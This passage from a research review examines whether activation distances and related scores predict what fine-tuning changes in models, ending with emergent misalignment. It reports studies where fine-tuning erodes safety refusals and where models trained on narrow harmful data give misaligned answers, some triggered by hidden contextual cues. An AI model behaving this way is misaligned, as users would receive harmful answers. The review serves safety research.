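| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| NLEEP | 4% | 73% |

Even the score that most often ranked first for each task did not do so in 44% of segmentation setups and 27% of classification setups. The best score for classification was the worst for segmentation.

They also changed one part of the setup at a time and calculated the Kendall correlation between the order of the five scores before and after each change. A value of 1 means that the change did not affect the order.

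| What changed | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of source models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The target dataset mattered most. For segmentation, a correlation of 0.23 means that two target datasets agreed on which of two scores was better only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The pool of models mattered least here, but the pools overlapped heavily because each contained 11 of the same 16 models or 14 of the same 19. Huang and colleagues replaced the whole pool, which is a much bigger change.

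Changing the measure of success could also change which score won. In classification, NLEEP won 93% of setups when success meant a high Pearson correlation. When success meant choosing a single model with accuracy close to the best available, NLEEP won 30% and LogME 53%.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, found a similar gap between ranking all models and finding the best one. They fine-tuned 23 models on 14 medical imaging tasks. No model was in the top three on every task, so a fixed ranking could not succeed as it did on the older benchmark. Their new score had an average Kendall correlation of 0.43 on the nine segmentation tasks and 0.35 on the five classification and regression tasks. Its three highest-ranked models included the actual best on four of the segmentation tasks, where about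 one would be expected by chance. They never included the best on the classification and regression tasks, although the score ranked the full set better than established scores did. Fine-tuning only the three highest-ranked models cut the recorded computing time for segmentation by 86%.

### Redrawing the same target dataset

The simplest source of instability is which examples happen to be in the target dataset, and a developer cannot avoid it. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, using eight medical image datasets as targets and, for each, 12 candidate models with the same architecture but different training data. They drew subsets of 5% to 75% of each target's training images, keeping the classes in the same proportions, and repeated every draw with five random seeds. They then ranked the candidates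 with seven scores, including LEEP, NLEEP, LogME and H-score.

Smaller subsets gave less stable rankings for every score. The worst case was a set of breast ultrasound images, where 5% of the training data is only about 27 images. LogME ranked a model trained on blood cells first in four of the five draws and last in the other. LEEP ranked that model last every time, but ranked a model trained on abdominal scans anywhere from first to fifth. LEEP was the most stable score on small datasets, and H-score was the least stable overall. NLEEP and another score sometimes produced no usable ranking.

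Claßen and colleagues also examined the "true" ranking that the scores are supposed to predict. They fine-tuned every candidate twice, once for the highest accuracy and once for the highest AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, and medical researchers often prefer it when one class is rare. They repeated the fine-tuning on two 5% subsets. Here are the ranks of five of the 12 candidates on the breast images, calculated from their published results.

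| Candidate's original training data | All data, by accuracy | All data, by AUROC | First 5% subset, by AUROC | Second 5% subset, by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 (tied) |
| Abdominal scans | 2 (tied) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blood cells | 2 (tied) | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Colon tissue | 2 (tied) | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 8 (tied) | 10 | 1 | 6 |

The model trained on abdominal scans always did well, but the other models' ranks changed a great deal. The breast test set has only 156 images, and four correct answers separated the most accurate model from the four tied for second place. No score can reliably predict a ranking that changes when the developer repeats the experiment. Larger datasets do not always help, because the models may be nearly equal. On one target, every model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99.

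Claßen and colleagues found low agreement between the seven scores and the rankings of the fine-tuned models on all eight targets, whether they used accuracy or AUROC, and even when they computed the scores on all the training data. They conclude that medical images themselves cause problems for these scores, and that using AUROC instead of accuracy does not explain earlier failures. However, they tested only one architecture, and if the rankings of the fine-tuned models were unstable, that would lower the agreement for any score.

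### Activations that change during fine-tuning

All the main scores use activations or predictions from before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate how well a new last layer would perform on the original activations, because the fine-tuned ones do not exist yet. The theory behind LEEP also assumes that the rest of the model is frozen. Under that assumption, LEEP is never higher than the average log-probability that the best new last layer would give to the correct labels.

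The starting activations can be a poor guide to final accuracy when the whole model is fine-tuned. Suppose one class has activations (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so H is 0. No linear rule classifies more than three of the four points correctly, but a model with one more trainable layer can separate the classes. A candidate with a low score may therefore end up as accurate as one with a high score.

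You et al. argue that better fine-tuning methods generally raise accuracy without changing the order of the models. Claßen et al. found changes in rank, which suggests that this does not hold when the models are close.

The scores also do not show whether starting from a pre-trained model helps at all. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, a network with random initial weights came second of 23 at estimating age from brain scans, and a score that ranks only pre-trained models would have left it out.

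### Consequences for predicting spread

LEEP, LogME and H-score need examples labelled with the correct answers. A developer worried about unwanted spread usually has no such set, because nobody knows before fine-tuning which prompts will draw harmful answers. The developer could instead collect harmful and harmless answers and measure how well the model's activations separate them. That would show whether the model can represent the difference, but not whether training will make it give harmful answers. A model might distinguish good medical advice from bad almost perfectly and still always give the good advice.

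Distances between prompts avoid this problem because they need no labels, but tests of them can still go wrong in the ways described above. Most of the evidence on stability comes from image models, although researchers have also built a transferability score for language models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. A distance that works for one set of models, behaviours and prompts may fail on another. It may separate coding questions from poetry but be unable to rank 20 questions about health, just as LogME lost most of its usefulness when the extreme models were removed.

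Some questions may draw harmful answers from almost any misaligned model, whatever data caused the misalignment. If so, a fixed ranking of questions, like the one that won the image benchmark, could predict the results of a new fine-tuning run quite well. A distance is useful only if it predicts better than such a ranking. Researchers can test this by training on several datasets and checking whether the distance predicts how the order of the questions changes from one dataset to another.

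Researchers should also repeat each fine-tuning run with a different random seed. If the harmful-answer rates from two runs correlate at only 0.6, even a perfect forecast of the average rates would correlate at about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with a single run. Researchers should then judge a distance's correlation against a maximum of about 0.77 instead of 1.

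## Predicting transfer, forgetting and altered facts in language models

A developer who has chosen a model and a dataset needs to know what else the training will change. Fine-tuning a language model on one task can improve or damage its other skills, and it can also unintentionally alter facts it has learned and weaken its refusals. Researchers have tried to predict each of these side effects, some from distances between activations and others from gradients, word probabilities or records of earlier training runs.

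### Skills on other tasks

Similar subject matter is a poor guide to which skills fine-tuning will improve. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on ten tasks. The original model solved 9.8% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on arithmetic raised this to 13.4%, but training on code raised it to 19.2%. Training on maths problems, however, slightly lowered the score on code. The original model also correctly classified the sentiment of 63.6% of product reviews from the retailer Flipkart. Accuracy fell to 40.0% after training on Amazon reviews but rose to 83.9% after training to detect toxic text.

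Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this to answer length and label balance. Answers in GSM8K and the code dataset are long, whereas the arithmetic answers are short. The evidence on length comes from comparing these datasets, which also differ in other ways. The researchers tested label balance directly by changing the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart data. A model trained on the original data, in which about 20% of reviews are negative, classified 77.2% of film reviews correctly. When they raised the negative share to 50%, accuracy fell to 57.8%.

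They judged similarity by subject rather than measuring it inside the model, so activations might still have predicted these results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tested activations and found that plain similarity between them also fails as a predictor. Their alternative, the SAE-based Transferability Score (STS), is calculated in two steps and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break activations into features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept.

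1. Run training questions through the original model with and without two worked examples in the prompt. Keep the 100 features whose values change most.
2. Run questions from the target domain through the original model and add up the values of those 100 features. The average total is the score.

A second version replaces the sum in step 2 with the squared change that worked examples from the target domain cause in the same 100 features. The method assumes that worked examples in a prompt change the same features as fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 selected features were also among the 100 that changed most during training.

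Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems, and measured how much accuracy changed in the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The worked-example version of the score had correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 with the size of the change. The simpler version reached 0.90 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama, but only 0.60 for Gemma. With Qwen trained on code or on health dialogues, the worked-example version reached 0.77 and 0.71. This table compares the score with other measures for Qwen trained on LIMO:

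| Measure | Needs the fine-tuned model? | Correlation with size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the target domain | No | 0.03 |
| Similarity of activations, target and training domains | No | 0.11 |
| Similarity of activations before and after training | Yes | 0.61 |
| STS | No | 0.79 |

The second row is the kind of measure this report is about, and it predicted almost nothing.

The high correlations for STS should be discounted somewhat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated them on subjects selected for having the largest and smallest changes, which usually raises a correlation. Engineering also lost by far the most accuracy in all three models (in Gemma it fell by 9.3 points, and no other subject fell by more than 3.7), so a forecast that always put engineering first would have done quite well without using any activations. The score predicts the size of a change but not its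 direction, although nearly all the changes after training on LIMO were losses. It also worked poorly for reinforcement learning, where the worked examples picked out the wrong features.

### New entities and centred kernel alignment

Artificial settings let researchers control exactly what a model learns before fine-tuning. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on seven tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Each city appears only as a code number, so the model has to learn the map from the answers. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and took a model already trained on all seven tasks. He fine-tuned it on questions about the new cities from just one task and tested whether it could use them in the other six. The fine-tuning results also appeared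 at ICLR 2026 as *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*.

The predictor was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of activations arrange the same items in the same way. Let X hold one model's activations for n cities, one row per city, and Y another model's activations for the same cities. K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then list the inner products between all pairs of cities. After centring both matrices,

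CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (|K| × |L|)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and |K| is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations doesn't affect it. If each activation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Three cities at 1, 2 and 3 in one model and at 10, 20 and 30 in another give a CKA of 1. With 10, 30 and 20 in the second model, it falls to 0.25.

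Park trained a separate model on each task and calculated the CKA between every pair. Knowledge of the new cities tended to transfer more readily between tasks with a high CKA. Learning the cities through angle questions helped on every other task, but learning them through distance questions helped on none. The distance model also had unusually low CKA with the others. Adding distance questions to another task's data made the results worse than training on that task alone.

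Park describes the prediction as weak and the evidence as correlational. CKA is symmetric, so it cannot explain why the tasks that taught the new cities best often gained least from other tasks. Using it for prediction also requires training a model from scratch for every task, which is impractical for large language models.

A follow-up gives stronger evidence that activations matter. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 copies of such a model that differed only in their random seeds. They fine-tuned each copy on a new task using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, then tested it on mixed groups. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the copies had nearly the same loss before fine-tuning. Ranking the copies by that loss put 2 of the 15 best in the top tenth, where chance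 would put one or two. Ranking them by a linear probe of their activations before fine-tuning put 7 there.

They then trained two poor copies to reproduce a good copy's activations and kept this objective during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose to 28% and 27%. Training the poor copies to reproduce the good copy's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. The result partly held in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only for the later layers. These experiments show that activations affect how far a skill spreads, but not that the distance between two prompts predicts it.

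### Forgotten answers

Correcting one mistake can make a model forget the answer to a question that seems unrelated. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives an example in which training a model to answer a question about research methods made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. Jin and Ren corrected mistakes one at a time and recorded which of 3,600 older examples the model then got wrong. Each correction usually made the model lose 1% to 10% of the answers it had previously got right.

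They compared several forecasts, including these three:

- Past frequency ignores the new example and flags any old one that earlier corrections often broke.
- Fixed activations uses inner products of the original model's last-layer activations to estimate how much of the change carries over to each old example.
- Trained vectors come from a separate encoder, which learns from records of past forgetting to give two examples a high inner product if correcting one breaks the other. This forecast also takes past frequency into account.

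The table shows F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that the forecast flagged.

| Forecast | BART0, last layer trained | BART0, all layers trained | FLAN-T5 Large, last layer trained | FLAN-T5 Large, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| Fixed activations | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
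| Trained vectors | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

If training changes only the last layer, the tangent kernel reduces to an inner product of activations. In this setting, the fixed activations predicted forgetting better than how often each example had been forgotten before in two models, but worse in a third, larger one. When training changed every layer, they did much worse than a list of examples that the model tends to forget anyway. This is direct evidence that the simple last-layer argument for representational similarity does not hold in ordinary fine-tuning.

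The trained vectors predicted best overall, but they need a record of what earlier corrections broke. On kinds of task absent from that record, their F1 score was 50.1, against 46.2 for past frequency, and their score fell to 34.9 without past frequency as an input. Their forecasts still helped reduce forgetting. After a series of corrections, BART0 lost 9.3% of its earlier accuracy. Mixing randomly chosen old examples into the training cut the loss to 5.8%, and using the examples that the trained vectors flagged cut it to 1.6%.

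Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, extended this to whole tasks. They fine-tuned OLMo models on each of 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents from the original training data. They also compared similarity of representations with similarity of gradients, using OLMo-1B:

| Measure | Pearson correlation with forgetting |
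|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 |
| Similarity of text representations | 0.021 |
| Inner product of the two gradients | 0.061 |
| Inner product of the document's gradient with the actual change in weights | −0.003 |

Gradients did slightly better than representations, but neither was useful in practice. The last row is surprising because the inner product of the gradients determines the change in loss to first order. Either the first-order approximation failed over these training runs or the gradient estimates were too rough.

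Forgetting did follow a simple pattern, though. The rise in a document's loss can be approximated by multiplying two numbers, one for how much forgetting the task causes and one for how easily the model forgets the document. If one task raises the loss on three documents by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and another raises it by 0.2 on the first, this rule predicts rises of 0.4 and 0.8 on the other two. The rule accounted for more than half the variation, and adding two more pairs of numbers raised R² to at least 0.69. The model therefore largely forgets the same documents whatever task it learns. The pattern was weaker in newer and more capable model families.

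Jin and Ren used it to predict forgetting on new tasks. They measured the damage on 30 examples after training and used earlier runs to estimate the rest. On one test this gave an F1 score of 58.2, compared with 55.5 for a trained text encoder and 6.4 for guessing. The advantage over the encoder is small, and the method needs some training on the new task before it can predict anything.

### Edited facts and newly learned words

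Gradients have a better record when someone edits a single fact. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also conclude that he speaks Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, predict whether a related fact will follow using

GradSim(x, y) = cosine of the angle between ∇P(answer to x) and ∇P(answer to y)

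where x is the edited fact, y is the related one, and ∇P is the gradient of the answer's probability. This is a tangent kernel for answer probabilities, with the lengths of the gradients removed. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B using two methods that rewrite selected weights, and found correlations of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well related facts followed.

The measure also helps explain some errors. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raised it for the other. In a model that handles both Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had almost no similarity, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

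However, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's probability for facts that should have stayed the same. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that the measure is specific to facts that ought to change, but it is a serious gap for a developer worried about unwanted side effects. Qin and colleagues also did not test activation similarity on the same edits, so the 0.85 figure doesn't show that gradients are the better choice.

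The amount of spread also depends on how surprising the new text is. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 short texts, each with one of 12 keywords. One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

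priming score = average over test prompts of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1% on one prompt and stays the same on another, the score is the average of 100 and 1, or 50.5.

Sun and colleagues compared eight possible predictors, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best was the probability the model gave the text's keyword before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more predictable ones caused very little. The relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and appeared after the model had seen a text only three times. An intervention also suggests that a keyword's low probability causes the priming. In the 48 texts that caused the most priming, they added intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. The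 median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM 2 still learned the text.

The formula for a single training step suggests why keyword probability works as a predictor, because a low probability means a large error on the training example. Distance can at best stand in for the formula's other factor, the tangent kernel, so a forecast might need both. The size of the error can't be the whole explanation, because priming increased with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism. Keyword probability forecasts how much a text will spread, but not where. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs after a text about colours, but Sun and colleagues did not measure the distance to those prompts.

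### Lost refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning often weakens those refusals even when the new data are harmless. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether refusals survive better if the safety examples are unlike the later data. They ranked 7,774 safety examples by the cosine similarity between their last-token activations and those of the later data. They then trained Llama 2 models on the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar or all 7,774, and fine-tuned each model on the later data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

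| Later training data | 7B: most similar | 7B: least similar | 7B: all | 13B: most similar | 13B: least similar | 13B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 74.3 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 73.3 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 44.7 | 39.7 | 32.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
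| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 39.0 | 35.7 | 29.7 | 80.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

Dissimilar safety data gave safer models in seven of the eight comparisons here, and in all eight when Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 safety examples. This fits the idea that training changes nearby behaviour most. Randomly chosen safety examples usually gave results between those of similar and dissimilar data.

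Most of the gaps are small, however. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, where the difference between two models has a margin of error of up to about 8 points if we treat their answers as independent. In the 13B model, part of the gap existed before the later training began. In seven of the eight cases, using all the safety examples worked better than using only the 5,000 least similar, often by more than the similarity effect. Similarity therefore seems to have a real but modest influence on how well refusals last, and the amount of safety data mattered more.

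## Distance between prompts and the spread of emergent misalignment

Li and colleagues have run the most direct test of whether representational distance can predict where misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data, then checked whether the prompts closest to the training prompts in the original model's representations drew the most harmful answers. They found a strong correlation across groups of prompts, but it is probably much weaker for single prompts.

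### The test on 822 prompts

They used four training sets: Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and three collections of bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on one to three of these sets each, which produced 12 models.

The prompts used to test the 12 models came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. Many real prompts leave little room for a harmful answer, so Li and colleagues filtered them. They drew 2,000 at random, had a small model answer them under a system prompt telling it to be evil, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for harm.

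1. Run the training prompts through the original model, record the activation of the last prompt token at a middle layer, and calculate the centroid.
2. Record the same activation for each test prompt and calculate its cosine distance from the centroid.
3. Fine-tune the model and have it answer each test prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token.
4. Have another model, GPT-5.4, score each answer from 0 to 100 for harm.
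5. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into equal bins of at most 20, and correlate the distance of each bin with its average harm score.

Harm fell with distance in all 12 cases. The average Spearman correlation was −0.731 and the average Pearson correlation was −0.718. Before fine-tuning, the same models had average correlations of −0.067 and −0.098, although their harm scores could vary by more than 20 points. The pattern therefore can't be explained simply by these models already answering prompts close to the training data badly.

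### Other layers, prompts and measures

The first two steps use only the original model, so they could serve as a forecast, except that Li and colleagues report each correlation at the layer where it was strongest, which a developer cannot know before fine-tuning. Their results for the other layers show the correlation at many of them, so it does not depend on choosing one particular layer. A layer fixed in advance would still give a weaker average correlation than −0.73. Choosing the layer on one training set and testing it on another would show how much weaker.

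The result also holds without filtering the prompts. On all 2,000 prompts, four models trained on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.745. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B also gave more harmful answers to nearer prompts. The relationship was weaker when GPT-OSS-120B was trained on insecure code, perhaps because it gave few harmful answers.

The choice of distance matters more. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave a correlation with the wrong sign because it mostly tracked the length of the activations. After training on bad medical advice, longer activations were again associated with more harm, but the prompts with longer activations were nearer to the centroid, so the correlation had the expected sign. This would happen if the medical training prompts had longer activations than most of the test prompts. The sign of a Euclidean forecast can then depend on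 the length of the training prompts' activations, which is a good reason to prefer cosine distance in this model.

### From bins to single prompts

Averaging 20 prompts removes most of what is peculiar to each one, so the correlation across bins is usually much higher than the correlation across individual prompts. A simple model can estimate the size of the difference, though this calculation is not from Li and colleagues.

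Suppose a prompt's harm score is a straight-line function of its distance plus random noise, and that the noise is independent from prompt to prompt. Prompts in the same bin have nearly the same distance, so averaging k of them leaves the effect of distance intact and divides the variance of the noise by k. If r is the correlation for single prompts and R the correlation for bins, then

R² / (1 − R²) = k × r² / (1 − r²)

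With R = 0.72, the left-hand side is 0.518 / 0.482, or about 1.08. Dividing by k = 20 gives 0.054, so r² is 0.054 / 1.054 = 0.051 and r is about 0.23.

| | Bins of 20 prompts | Single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (ignoring the sign) | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Share of variation that distance accounts for | 52% | 5% |
| Chance that the nearer of two is the more harmful | 76% | 57% |

The last row also assumes that distances and harm scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Li and colleagues' paper gives no correlation for single prompts, but anyone could calculate it directly from their scores, which would be better than relying on this estimate.

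A correlation of 0.23 across 822 prompts is far too large to be due to chance (95% interval about 0.16 to 0.29). A developer could reasonably use distance to decide which broad groups of prompts to test first, but it would be a poor way to decide that a particular prompt is safe.

Some of the noise comes from the scoring rather than the prompts. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.601 with GPT-5.4's. Two other models scored 1,000 answers, and their correlation with GPT-5.4 also averaged 0.601. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5.4 is a reliable judge. That seems generous for scores of single answers, though averaging over a bin reduces the noise. If the human and model scores are equally noisy and their errors are independent, 60% of the variation in the scores reflects real differences in harm. The correlation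 between distance and real harm would then be about 0.23 / √0.60, or 0.3. Sampling many answers to each prompt, instead of one, might raise it further.

A single harm score also merges different kinds of behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The researchers also warn that the usual rates depend on the questions, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Distance may predict some of these behaviours better than others, and an average would hide this.

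### Open-ended prompts

Distance might predict harm only because it tracks a simpler property of a prompt, such as how open-ended it is. A request for advice leaves a model more room to do harm than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how much freedom each prompt gives the model, from 0 to 100. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, the more open-ended prompts lay much closer to the training prompts, as expected, because those datasets consist of people asking for advice. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance were not strongly correlated.

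Open-endedness therefore cannot explain the results for the four models trained on insecure code, but it may explain some of the correlation in the other eight. Suppose distance correlated at −0.6 with open-endedness, and open-endedness correlated at 0.4 with harm. Distance would then correlate at −0.24 with harm even if it had no influence of its own. Comparing only equally open-ended prompts would separate the effect of distance from that of open-endedness, but Li and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

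*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* gives independent evidence that it matters how easily a prompt allows a coherent but misaligned reply. A language model sorted 240 prompts into three groups by this property, without seeing any answers. It put "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" in the highest group and a question about old rules for cooking steak in the lowest. After fine-tuning, prompts in the higher groups generally drew more misaligned answers in all three models tested. This sorting uses neither activations nor the training data, so a distance based on activations should predict misalignment better than the groups do to be worth the extra work.

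The three advice datasets lie close together in the model, so distance ranks the test prompts in nearly the same order for all three. They therefore cannot show whether distance predicts better than a fixed ranking of the prompts. Li and colleagues also trained Olmo and Gemma on insecure code and on medical advice, which lie far apart, but they do not report whether the order of the prompts changes as the distances predict.

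### Models told to be harmful

Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model taking on an evil persona. Li and colleagues reasoned that a persona should affect all prompts alike, whatever their distance from the training data. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models. They made the original models harmful either with a system prompt that told the model to be evil or by placing eight harmful question-and-answer examples before each test prompt. The table gives the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure-code prompts across all 2,000 test prompts.

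| Source of the harm | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | 49.9 |
| Eight harmful examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning produced a strong negative correlation in every model. Li and colleagues report average correlations of −0.082 for the evil system prompt and +0.429 for the examples, and conclude that emergent misalignment differs from a general change of persona.

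The average correlation of −0.082 is misleading because it combines a strong negative correlation in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma. In Olmo, the evil system prompt produced a slightly stronger negative correlation than fine-tuning did. Olmo may do more harm on prompts near the insecure code whenever something pushes it towards harm. If so, its result after fine-tuning is weak evidence about spread from the training data. Gemma is better evidence for Li and colleagues' claim, since fine-tuning reversed a strong pattern.

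Another weakness of the comparison with the eight examples is that Li and colleagues measured distance from the insecure code, while the examples were answers to general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. If harm spreads from examples in a prompt to similar questions, distance should be measured from those examples. The experiment also doesn't rule out a persona that appears more readily on prompts resembling the data that produced it.

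### Changing the format of the training data

If distance matters, moving the training data farther from the test prompts should reduce emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting training sets in a different format while keeping their content. One set teaches a model unpopular tastes, and such training is also known to cause emergent misalignment. In the original version, a user asks what music the model likes and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a Python function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same answer. The researchers also converted bad medical advice into code, and turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for coding advice.

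They then asked each fine-tuned model Betley and colleagues' questions and measured how often the answers were both misaligned and coherent. Changing the format reduced this rate in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. The code versions lie much farther from the advice data in the model's activations, so the result fits the distance account for the two datasets that began as ordinary conversation.

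The case of insecure code is less clear. Li and colleagues write in their introduction that advice data cause more misalignment than code data, but elsewhere they describe misalignment dropping both when advice is rewritten as code and when code is rewritten as advice. If rewriting insecure code as advice did reduce misalignment, distance would be a poor explanation, because advice is closer to the test questions.

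Format can also matter for reasons unrelated to distance. Rewriting changes the answers as well as the prompts, and probably changes the length of the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model in turn on risky and safe financial advice. A few dozen safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

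### Moving the test prompts closer

Other researchers kept the training data fixed and varied the test prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt was changed to a fishing trip.

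The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Under normal testing, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, but a system prompt that asked for the answer inside a Python string raised this to 22.3%. Similarly, in *ContextLift* (2026), adding general safety examples to harmful training data reduced misaligned answers from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. One sentence hinting at the subject of the harmful data raised the rate again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

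The researchers deliberately varied resemblance to the training data, so these experiments give better evidence than a correlation would that this resemblance causes harmful answers. But they chose the cues by subject and format, and cosine distance may not rank such cues correctly.

The mixed datasets also show a weakness in using the centroid. When 80% of the training prompts are ordinary conversation, the centroid of the whole set lies near ordinary questions, so distance from it would predict the most harm on those questions, where these models did almost none. Measuring from the harmful examples alone might work, but the developer would first have to know which examples are harmful. Li and colleagues did not face this problem because their training sets contained only harmful examples.

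Where the harmless data fall in a model's activation space seems to matter too. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* identifies a region of this space in two Qwen models that predicts whether harmless data mixed into the training will prevent misalignment. Rewriting harmless data to fall inside this region substantially reduced misalignment. In the same experiments, lengthening the test prompts alone could greatly change the measured rate of misalignment.

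### Rewording the same question

Distance did much worse at predicting how a question's wording affects the answer. Li and colleagues took eight of Betley and colleagues' questions and made 200 versions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end. They sampled 30 answers to each version and averaged the harm scores. These additions hardly change a question's meaning, but the average spread in harm across versions of a question was 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. In a second experiment, they used 100 paraphrases of each question.

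They again grouped the versions by distance, into 20 bins, and averaged the correlation over the eight questions. They used the original model's activations averaged over its response, because an added token would directly affect the activation at the end of the prompt. The table compares distance with two other predictors. The misalignment direction comes from earlier work that looked for a single direction shared by all misaligned models, an idea that Li and colleagues dispute.

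| Model and training data | Change | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
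| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

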